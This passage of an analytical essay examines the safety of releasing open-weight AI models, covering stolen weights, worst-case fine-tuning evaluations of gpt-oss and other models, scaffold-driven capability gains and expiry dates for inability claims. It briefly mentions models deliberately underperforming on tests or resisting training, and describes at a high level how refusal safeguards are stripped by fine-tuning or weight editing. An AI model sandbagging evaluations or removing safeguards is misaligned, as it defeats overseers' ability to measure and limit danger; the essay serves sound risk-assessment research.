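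But suppose six months of hosting would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. If the gains from publication halve every year, waiting reduces the 10 units to about 7.1. The developer publishes only if the model proves harmless, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 7.1, or about 6.4. Waiting is better than publishing now, even though most models the developer delays would have been harmless.

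The conclusion depends on the chance of danger and on how much the developer learns while waiting. If the chance of danger is only 5%, publishing now is worth 7.5 and waiting about 6.7. Suppose instead that the chance is the original 10%, but six months of hosting would expose only half of the dangerous models, and the loss from publishing a dangerous one shrinks with age as the gains do. Waiting is then worth just under 5, no better than publishing at once.

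Developers sometimes discover important problems in use that they missed in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to design new tests. If OpenAI had published the weights after the first round of tests, it could still have improved the tests, but it could not have paused everyone's access while it did so.

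However, hosting a model is a poor test of some of the dangers of publishing its weights. A company that offers only a chat window will learn how people misuse it, but much less about what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning or with tools the company never connected. Hosting is therefore more useful if the developer also spends that time testing altered versions of the model with those tools. Some developers widen access in stages rather than making a single release decision.

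Delaying the release of weights also has disadvantages for people outside the company. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let poorly funded groups adapt models to minority languages and let users keep sensitive data on their own devices. These people go without those benefits during the delay, and a developer that makes its money from hosting may undervalue their losses.

### Stolen weights

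A developer can fully withdraw a hosted model only if nobody else has a copy. If someone steals the weights, the developer can still switch off its own service, but the thief's copy will keep working. The opportunity claim then lapses just as it does after publication. A developer who says only that its model has no internet access is therefore implicitly assuming that nobody has stolen the weights.

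Theft usually puts the weights in fewer hands than publication does, so the argument's fourth premise, that at least one holder is both willing and able to do harm, depends less on the number of holders. But a thief who can break into a leading AI company is probably more skilled than the average downloader and may well intend harm. Bengio and colleagues add that stolen models would on average be more capable than open-weight ones, and that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

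Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only moderately reassuring, because thieves have little reason to announce a theft and companies may not notice or disclose one. They report that some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

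Even a small chance of theft can matter in the invented example. If a thief took the weights soon after launch and posted them publicly, the expected number of harmful uses would again be about 17. A 3% chance of this adds about 0.5 to the expected total for the hosted model, which doubles it. Eliminating the risk of theft would then prevent as many expected harmful uses as noticing misuse instantly.

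*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats protecting weights as a matter of national security, comparable to keeping weapons materials away from terrorists. Companies may not be able to protect weights alone. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats. They think coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but expect others, such as securing facilities and hardware supply chains, to take years.

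## How is inability tested in a model that anyone can retrain?

An inability claim about published weights covers every version of the model that a holder could realistically make, and nobody can test them all. Evaluators instead use worst-case fine-tuning, in which they try to build the most dangerous versions they can and measure how far these fall short of causing the harm. The result is convincing only if the evaluators try about as hard as a real attacker would.

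### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the argument as a chain of claims. First, a red team, a group that takes the attacker's side, lists the ways users or AI systems could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for complete instructions for making a biological weapon.

Testing directly whether a model can help someone carry out a harmful strategy would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks. These are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful strategy either. One example from Clymer and colleagues is scoring above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development. A model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to guide anyone through it, though one that answers them all might still be of little use in a laboratory. A good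 proxy task tests an ability the harm requires, and is preferably easier than causing the harm.

The evaluators then fine-tune the model to do the proxy tasks, for example by training it on red teamers' demonstrations. Without this step, a low score might be due only to poor prompting or, in a more advanced model, to deliberate underperformance.

If the fine-tuned model still fails, the developer has to argue that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. This could be false if the training run goes badly, if the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or if the model can do the task by a method that none of them contains. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought that researchers did not yet understand the assumptions behind this argument well. They preferred supervised fine-tuning, in which a model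 learns to imitate good examples, to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Failure under reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that never finds a good approach never earns the reward that would reinforce it.

Finally, the developer has to argue that the model will keep failing as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies. For a published model, I think these amount to the same claim, since attackers are among the people modifying it. This is also the weakest step, because a red team with limited time has to match the most capable hostile person who will ever have a copy.

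Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team probably won't find the best scaffold for a task. They suggest that a developer could watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but this requires secure weights. A developer who publishes the weights needs a margin of safety instead. It has to show that the model also fails much easier versions of the task, so that even a considerably better attacker would probably fail.

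### Why the shipped model is the wrong thing to test

When a model declines a dangerous request, it might lack the knowledge to answer or it might only have learned to refuse. Testing the model as shipped doesn't distinguish these cases. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used software that removes a model's safeguards and tests it before and after to measure how much the results change.

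They studied ten models from two families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). For each model they took two measurements:

- Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers rather than refuses. The team wrote 1,111 such requests with the help of another model, covering biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.
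- Accuracy is the model's score on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. The team read off which of the four options the model considered most probable, so even a model inclined to refuse still gave an answer.

Multiplying a model's accuracy by its compliance gives an estimate of its "effective dangerous capabilities". If a and c are the accuracy and compliance of the released model, and a′ and c′ are those of the altered model, the safety gap is a′c′ − ac.

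The team removed safeguards in two main ways: fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and directly editing the weights to suppress refusals without any training. They also fine-tuned models on small sets of harmless examples to see what a well-meaning user might do by accident.

For the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, where guessing would score 25%. Removing safeguards barely changed these figures, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically fewer than 5% to up to 95%.

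The product of the two stayed below 0.05 for most shipped models, whatever their size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which complied more often than the others even before anyone altered it. If an altered model complied with 95% of requests, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest Llama and 0.81 for the largest. These are rough upper limits, not measured results, because compliance varied with the model and the method. The gap grew with scale because larger models knew more, and refusal training hid that knowledge about equally well at every size. A developer who tested only the shipped versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between a very small model and one 400 times larger. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

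An attacker also doesn't have to accept a much worse model. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in the larger models. Editing the weights directly had little effect on quality.

The measure is crude because it combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with knowledge of harmless ones, so it will overstate the danger if a model answers dangerous questions less accurately. The study also covered only two model families, both with fairly ordinary safeguards. But for an inability claim, the larger limitation is probably that the test understates the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals without giving the models any tools or training them in the dangerous subjects, and a skilled person with the weights could do both.

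### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to account for retraining by outsiders before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

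That last assumption depends more on skill than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost about $4 million, which the imagined attacker might be able to afford. Expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments are probably bigger obstacles.

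Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team tested biology and cybersecurity but left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to High there and they doubted that a little more training would change this.

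Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability. They then gave one version further training in biology and another further training in cybersecurity.

#### Biology

The team trained the biology version to use a web browser while working on biology questions. They also gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because the model had trailed human experts most at this task in early experiments. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

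| Test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the benchmark |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and little-known knowledge | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the benchmark |
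| Finding errors in unpublished protocols that experts had used themselves | 36.4% for an 80th-percentile expert | Below the benchmark |

The shipped model scored about 0% on the first test because it refused to answer, so a developer who tested only that version would not have learned that another version beat the experts.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse on the other three tests. The one-point lead means little, because o3 is ahead on the multiple-choice test in the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often only slightly, and its lead over them was statistically significant on the unpublished protocols.

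SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more question sets. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio still judged it less reliable than o3 overall and found its answers less deep.

#### Cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The model had a terminal with security tools installed and a browser that blocked pages containing solutions. The team then tested it on professional-level challenges that it hadn't trained on, and on five simulated networks where it had to link several steps of an attack.

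The extra training improved the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error and left it 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks unaided. The team also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

Repeated attempts helped more. The team modelled the chance of solving a challenge at least once in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for correlation between attempts. The attempts are independent when α is 1, and extra attempts help less when it is lower, because a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They note that an attacker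 searching open-source code on his own machine could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, which explains why training on hacking challenges didn't help much. This is only partly reassuring, because people can build a better scaffold after the weights are public, and it might correct some of these faults.

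#### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the fine-tuned model. It then released the weights under a permissive licence.

I think the case for inability was much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. The model couldn't complete any of the simulated networks, including four that OpenAI classed as easy, which left a visible margin of safety. In biology, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. The biology conclusion therefore depended a lot on the two protocol tests, where the model fell short of experts.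 According to the model card, gpt-oss also can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

These tests are all proxies for how much a model helps novices, which is how High is defined. The most direct way to measure that help is an uplift trial, in which people attempt a task with and without the model, but Wallace and colleagues mostly compared the model's answers with those of experts. They acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for key steps and that the results are noisy.

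#### What outside reviewers thought

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question the team for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. As a result, it added training data on protocol errors and the test based on unpublished protocols. That test later provided much of the evidence.

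OpenAI's reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations vary in strength. Reviewers wanted it to use a stronger scaffold throughout, and OpenAI replied that its partial experiments suggested this would add little. They also wanted an estimate of how much an open model could help where closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, since closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions. That may be right, but relying on such harmless questions is also a limitation of the tests.

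The remaining recommendation was to drop the published-protocol test from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. But if the test is a poor proxy for real troubleshooting, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

METR (2025) describes its review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This is understandable for a company preparing a release, but an attacker has no such deadline. The reviewers examined OpenAI's method but did not try to make the model dangerous themselves.

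### Inkling and other models of 2026

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is currently focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. It offers Inkling for download and for fine-tuning through its own service, Tinker. A large part of what the company sells is therefore ease of retraining, which makes an inability claim hard to support.

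Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out Inkling's worst-case capabilities. The internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and checked both whether the model had dangerous knowledge and whether it could use it. They also covered many other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. In each area, Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

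Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tried to make it break its developer's rules on misuse, and Handshake AI examined how it responded to vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

FAR.AI's work bears most directly on inability. The other three organisations mainly tested how the model behaves, which anyone with the weights can change by retraining it. However, according to NVIDIA's page for the model, the evaluators also used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what it could do without its safeguards.

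Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was not likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a weaker claim than saying that Inkling lacks dangerous abilities, because it could be true even if Inkling and its rivals were all dangerous. The company does say that matching existing models is not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility might make harmful abilities easier to use. Because Inkling accepts images, Thinking Machines can't use OpenAI's argument that a text-only model is of limited use in a laboratory.

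Tests like these still seem uncommon. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies should train versions of their models for particular dangerous tasks, to see how capable someone could make them at those tasks. He writes that only OpenAI has committed to this, and that there is limited evidence that it has followed through.

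### What a failed attempt is worth

If evaluators produce one version of a model that can do the harmful task, the inability claim is false. If they produce a hundred versions that can't, the claim may still be false, because someone else might succeed with the next one. The best score they reach is therefore a lower bound on the best score that anyone could reach. (With proxy tasks even success proves less than it might seem to, since it establishes only the ability to do the proxy.)

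If evaluators try to make a model dangerous and fail, how much this should reassure them depends on how likely they were to succeed if it could be done. Suppose, for illustration, that they initially think there is a 30% chance that some realistic attacker could make the model dangerous, and let q be the chance that their own attempt would succeed if that is true. After they fail, the probability should drop to 0.3(1 − q) / (0.3(1 − q) + 0.7), which is about 4% if q is 90% and about 18% if q is 50%. If they test only a shipped model that refuses every dangerous request, q is close to zero, because the model would refuse whether or not it had the ability, and the probability stays at about 30%.

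The evidence suggests that q was fairly high in OpenAI's case. Its team used the company's own reinforcement-learning system and unpublished data, which few attackers could match. The team also tried several methods, and those beyond the main training added little. For example, having several copies of the biology model vote on each answer didn't improve the results. If different kinds of effort stop helping at about the same level, the limit more plausibly lies in the model.

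But Wallace and colleagues also explain why they might have underestimated what retraining could achieve. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, whose failures Clymer and colleagues consider less informative. Wallace and colleagues did try supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity, but with examples from another AI model, so that test could draw out only the kinds of solution the other model had found.

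OpenAI does not describe these results entirely consistently. Wallace and colleagues say they aim to understand the "ceiling" for misuse, whereas the model card says its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds on capability. "Ceiling" is defensible if it refers to a particular kind of attacker. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so their result may well be an upper estimate for novices, though not for a state laboratory.

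A developer can avoid some of this confusion by stating how much effort the model withstood. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering biology out of training data, reports resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. A reader can compare this with the effort an attacker might make. It is harder to judge what would happen beyond the tested amount. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk as "poorly understood". If researchers could show that capability levels off well below the dangerous level as effort increases, a failed attempt to retrain the model would be much stronger evidence of inability.

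Until then, how far a model falls short of a dangerous capability matters more than the fact that it failed a test, and that margin is shrinking as models improve. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is too strong if it means that a model's failure on such tests is no evidence of safety, since nobody seriously worries that GPT-2 will help someone build a weapon, but it describes models near the threshold better. In the same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can at least keep monitoring its use.

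## Does an inability claim stay true as tools improve?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025 with fairly simple scaffolds. Anyone who runs the model now can use scaffolds written since then and pair it with newer models. The weights have not changed, but an inability claim also covers what the model can do with the tools and other models that users can add.

An inability claim about an open-weight model must hold for every version w′ of the weights and all the affordances a′ that a holder could obtain, for as long as anyone uses a copy. In the earlier notation, the harmful task must stay outside C(w′, a′), the set of tasks that w′ can reliably do with a′. People rarely lose access to software once it exists, so the range of versions and affordances mostly grows. A claim that is true at release can therefore become false later, and is then unlikely to become true again.

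The developer of a hosted model only needs an inability claim to hold for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a deployment window, the period in which the AI systems operate in the stated setting. Regulators would have to reassess the case before extending the window, much as they renew certificates in other industries. Auditors would also keep checking whether the case still holds, and revoke the certificate if it doesn't. If a new scaffold makes a hosted model dangerous, the host can add restrictions or stop serving it. A developer who publishes weights can't do either for copies people have already downloaded, so the deployment window in effect never ends.

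### The 2023 survey of cheap improvements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training run, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated each technique's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the model's test score by the same amount without the technique.

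Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, at about 0.1% of the cost of its original training. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

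Scaffolds could help without any fine-tuning. One scaffold, LATS, has a model explore several possible next steps, test its code and learn from failed attempts. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting, though Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train. But LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

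These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have chosen tests that favored their techniques. The measure is also unreliable where extra training barely helps. It gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a hard mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their figures seem implausibly high. The gain is meaningless for tasks that no model can do without tools, such as browsing the web. Developers now build many of these techniques into training, so they would probably add less to a current model.

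The survey also described Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests after its developers fine-tuned it to imitate detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This method can't improve the best models, because it needs a better model as a teacher. But as the best models improve, anyone with a copy of a published model will have better and better teachers for it.

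### The same model in different scaffolds

A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares the model's results in two harnesses, or scaffolds. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other.

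The model reached these scores at different reasoning settings, but the gap between harnesses was large at every setting. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's context management, which also made the runs cheaper. A tester with only the standard harness would have reported that the model failed most of the games at that setting, when the main problem was how it kept track of its work.

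This was a gap between two scaffolds at one time, not a gain over the years. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest the same. Both models are hosted, and the games aren't dangerous. Still, someone with a model's published weights could write a similar scaffold, since they can store all of the model's reasoning on their own machine.

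Measurements on open-weight models are more mixed. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal scaffold, which gives a model little more than a command line, with more elaborate commercial-style ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested several models in two scaffolds on electrical engineering problems.

| Model | Task | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
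| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Fixing faults in existing software | 33.7% | 34.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Writing whole programs | 45.1% | 52.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6 | Electrical engineering | 0.44 | 0.78 | *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* |
| Kimi K2.5 | Electrical engineering | 0.85 | 0.93 | *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* |

The large gap for GLM-4.6 is partly due to poor fit, because the lower-scoring scaffold was meant for editing code and the task was to write answers. Changing the scaffold can also lower a model's score. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GLM-4.6 scored 10.6% higher with Anthropic's scaffold than with the benchmark's own, while Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 12.8% lower with OpenAI's than with the benchmark's own.

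Other tests found small differences between scaffolds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models, including Kimi-K2.7-Code, on AI research and development tasks in three scaffolds. Each model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, although its average score varied somewhat more. The best score is more relevant to an inability claim, since a holder can try again. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also claims that the model's abilities transfer well between scaffolds. If so, a test in one current scaffold is a better guide to performance in the others, but not necessarily in scaffolds nobody has written yet.

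On the program-writing task, Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate scaffold. This is some reason to think that a weak model will stay unable to do a difficult task, even when people build scaffolds for stronger models. On the more routine fault-fixing task, however, the elaborate scaffold often helped weaker models more than the strongest ones.

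The evidence from cybersecurity is more worrying. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. With eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, they raised its score on a set of hacking exercises for high-school students by more than 40% relative to its starting score. This would cost about $16 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for gpt-oss. An early score can therefore be well below what someone with the model's weights could cheaply reach, although the exercises were easy and the result doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

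### Which tools count?

An inability claim has to allow for tools that the developer didn't supply, but it can't allow for every possible tool. An expert programmer paired with GPT-2 can ignore its output, so the pair can write any program that the programmer can write alone. If a′ may include a human expert or a much stronger model, C(w, a′) contains nearly everything for any weights w, and no inability claim is true. Absolute capability, which Sharkey and colleagues define over any hypothetical set of affordances, has this problem unless something limits the set.

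Suppose a developer publishes a small model and claims it can't write a working version of the rainfall program, which again stands in for a harm. The claim is false if any set-up that includes the model succeeds more than half the time. All the numbers are invented.

| What the holder adds to the small model | Cost per program | Success with the small model | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
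| Nothing | $0.10 | 2% | 0% |
| A scaffold that runs the program and returns errors | $1 | 30% | 0% |
| A stronger hosted model that rewrites the draft | $2 | 97% | 97% |
| A programmer who repairs the draft | $90 | 100% | 100%, but for $300 |
| A better scaffold that someone writes 18 months after release | $1 | 80% | 0% |

Clymer and colleagues limit inability claims to any "realistic setting", which includes unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This rules out fanciful tools, but it still allows a stronger model that anyone can pay to use or a programmer anyone can hire. On this reading, an inability claim about a small model is false only because of what the stronger model or the programmer can do.

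The main advantage of a cost ceiling is that testers can check the claim by spending up to the ceiling themselves. A ceiling of $10 excludes the programmer but still admits the stronger model, and it will admit more tools each year as prices fall. Wei and colleagues set a ceiling of eight processor-hours and also excluded all outside help, because help would make it unclear whether the model or the outside source produced the result. Excluding help rules out the stronger model, but real attackers do get help.

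An inability claim can be limited to tools that exist within a year of release. If someone writes a better scaffold in the second year, it doesn't count against the claim, but it will still work with copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The time limit therefore makes the claim easier to support without making the release any safer.

One test is whether the set-up would succeed without the small model. This deals with the stronger model directly, since the success rate is 97% either way. Clymer and colleagues use a similar test, counting AI systems as the cause of a catastrophe only if it would have been unlikely without their direct involvement. Applied only to success rates, though, the test also excludes the programmer's case, because the programmer always succeeds in the end, and it misses that the small model reduces the cost from $300 to $90.

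The comparison therefore has to hold the budget fixed. With $100, the programmer can finish with the small model's draft but not without it, so the claim is false. With $10, the claim is true until someone writes the better scaffold. With $300, a holder who wants only one program can finish without the small model, so it makes no difference. It is better to test several budgets, because testing only the largest could miss the range in which the model helps most.

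The same comparison can help decide whether to count tools that a model makes for itself. In a third harness, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats the resulting scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But the tools wouldn't have existed without the model, so for an inability claim they are evidence of what the model can do.

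Two difficulties remain. First, if several published models are equally useful, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each developer could claim that its own model made no difference. That argument is about marginal risk rather than inability. Second, a stronger hosted model might refuse to help with a real harm, but a holder might get round this by asking it only for the innocent parts of the work and using the small model for the rest. Neither model would succeed alone, so the small model would make a difference even if its only advantage was that it didn't refuse.

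A developer might argue that the stronger model's host would notice and block such requests. That is an opportunity claim about another company's model, and it lapses if someone publishes weights of similar strength.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, includes a step in which the developer defines the evaluation settings for each proxy task. Developers could use this step to list the tools, the budgets, the date and the comparison without the model.

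### From a safety margin to an expiry date

Suppose a model would need to score 60% on a set of proxy tasks to be dangerous, and testers reach 35% with the best fine-tuning and scaffold they can find. They allow 8 points for existing tools they missed or used badly, and expect new tools to add 10 points a year. The inability claim should then hold for (60 − 35 − 8)/10 = 1.7 years.

The allowance of 8 points is close to the gap between the lowest and highest scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in writing whole programs. The yearly rate is a guess, because Davidson and colleagues left the rate of improvement over time for future research, and the later studies mostly compare scaffolds that existed at about the same time. If new tools add 5 points a year, the claim lasts 3.4 years, but if they add 20, it lasts only about ten months. A cautious developer would therefore use a rate near the top of the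 plausible range.

Progress may also come in jumps, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. Suppose that, on top of the steady gains, there is a 10% chance each year of a new scaffold that adds 30 points. One such jump would use up the whole margin. The chance of at least one jump in 1.7 years is 1 − 0.9^1.7, or about 16%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to set the expiry date at about six months, instead of the 20 months that the steady gains alone would allow.

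Testers can also build in a margin by lowering the score that counts as success. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as met if the model passed at least half the tasks. For a published model this is less cautious than it looks, because seven independent attempts at a 10% success rate give someone with the weights a 52% chance of at least one success.

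A margin can also be measured in training computation. Clymer and colleagues suggest forecasting what a model could do from the relationship between computation and capability. If a model would need 50 times as much training computation to become dangerous, one technique with a gain of 5 reduces the margin to 10, a second such technique reduces it to 2, and a third eliminates it. This assumes that the gains fully multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect that they don't, because techniques that help with the same task probably have diminishing returns.

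Davidson and colleagues think a developer that monitors a model's use through an interface may need a smaller buffer, because it can restrict risky features or limit how often people use them, while a developer that publishes the weights needs a larger one.

### When the claim expires on published weights

Once the expiry date passes, the old tests no longer support the claim, but that doesn't mean the model has become dangerous. Someone has to repeat the tests with current tools, and if the model still falls well short, the testers can set a new date. Published weights make retesting easier because independent researchers can run the tests without the developer's permission, even if the developer has closed down.

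However, nobody is obliged to do this work, and the developer may not know when it has become urgent. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model, including changes to its tool use and agent capabilities. For an open-weight model, that change may be a scaffold written by someone unknown to the developer. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, altered versions on public platforms and warnings that companies share about incidents.

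If new tests show that a published model's risk has become unacceptable, Tse and colleagues say that mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem. What this can achieve depends on what the new danger requires:

- If it requires a stronger hosted model, that model's host can try to detect and block the requests.
- If it requires physical materials, suppliers can check their customers and orders. Companies that make DNA, for example, can screen the sequences that people order.
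- If it depends on flaws in other people's software, defenders can fix the flaws, perhaps using the same published model to find them.
- If it requires only a scaffold that anyone can copy, platforms can remove the scaffold, but people will keep and share copies just as they do with weights.

Most of these measures take time to prepare, so an expiry date is useful mainly as a deadline for the people who would have to carry them out. A developer who publishes with a 20-month margin gives them roughly 20 months' notice, and has a reason to wait if they would need three years.

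## Can dangerous capabilities be kept out of published weights?

If publication leaves a developer with only an inability claim, the developer can try to make that claim true before releasing the weights. It can try to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, make those refusals hard to remove, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. The resulting models may look the same to a user, since none of them gives a useful answer, but they differ greatly in what someone with the weights can do. Refusals don't support an inability claim, because the model still has the ability. Making them durable would help only if a determined attacker couldn't remove them, and so far determined attackers have been able to. Filtering the training data works better, mainly for specialised knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere.

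### Refusals

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of open-weight models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the newspaper's story as carried by the Irish Times, describes models that responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware.

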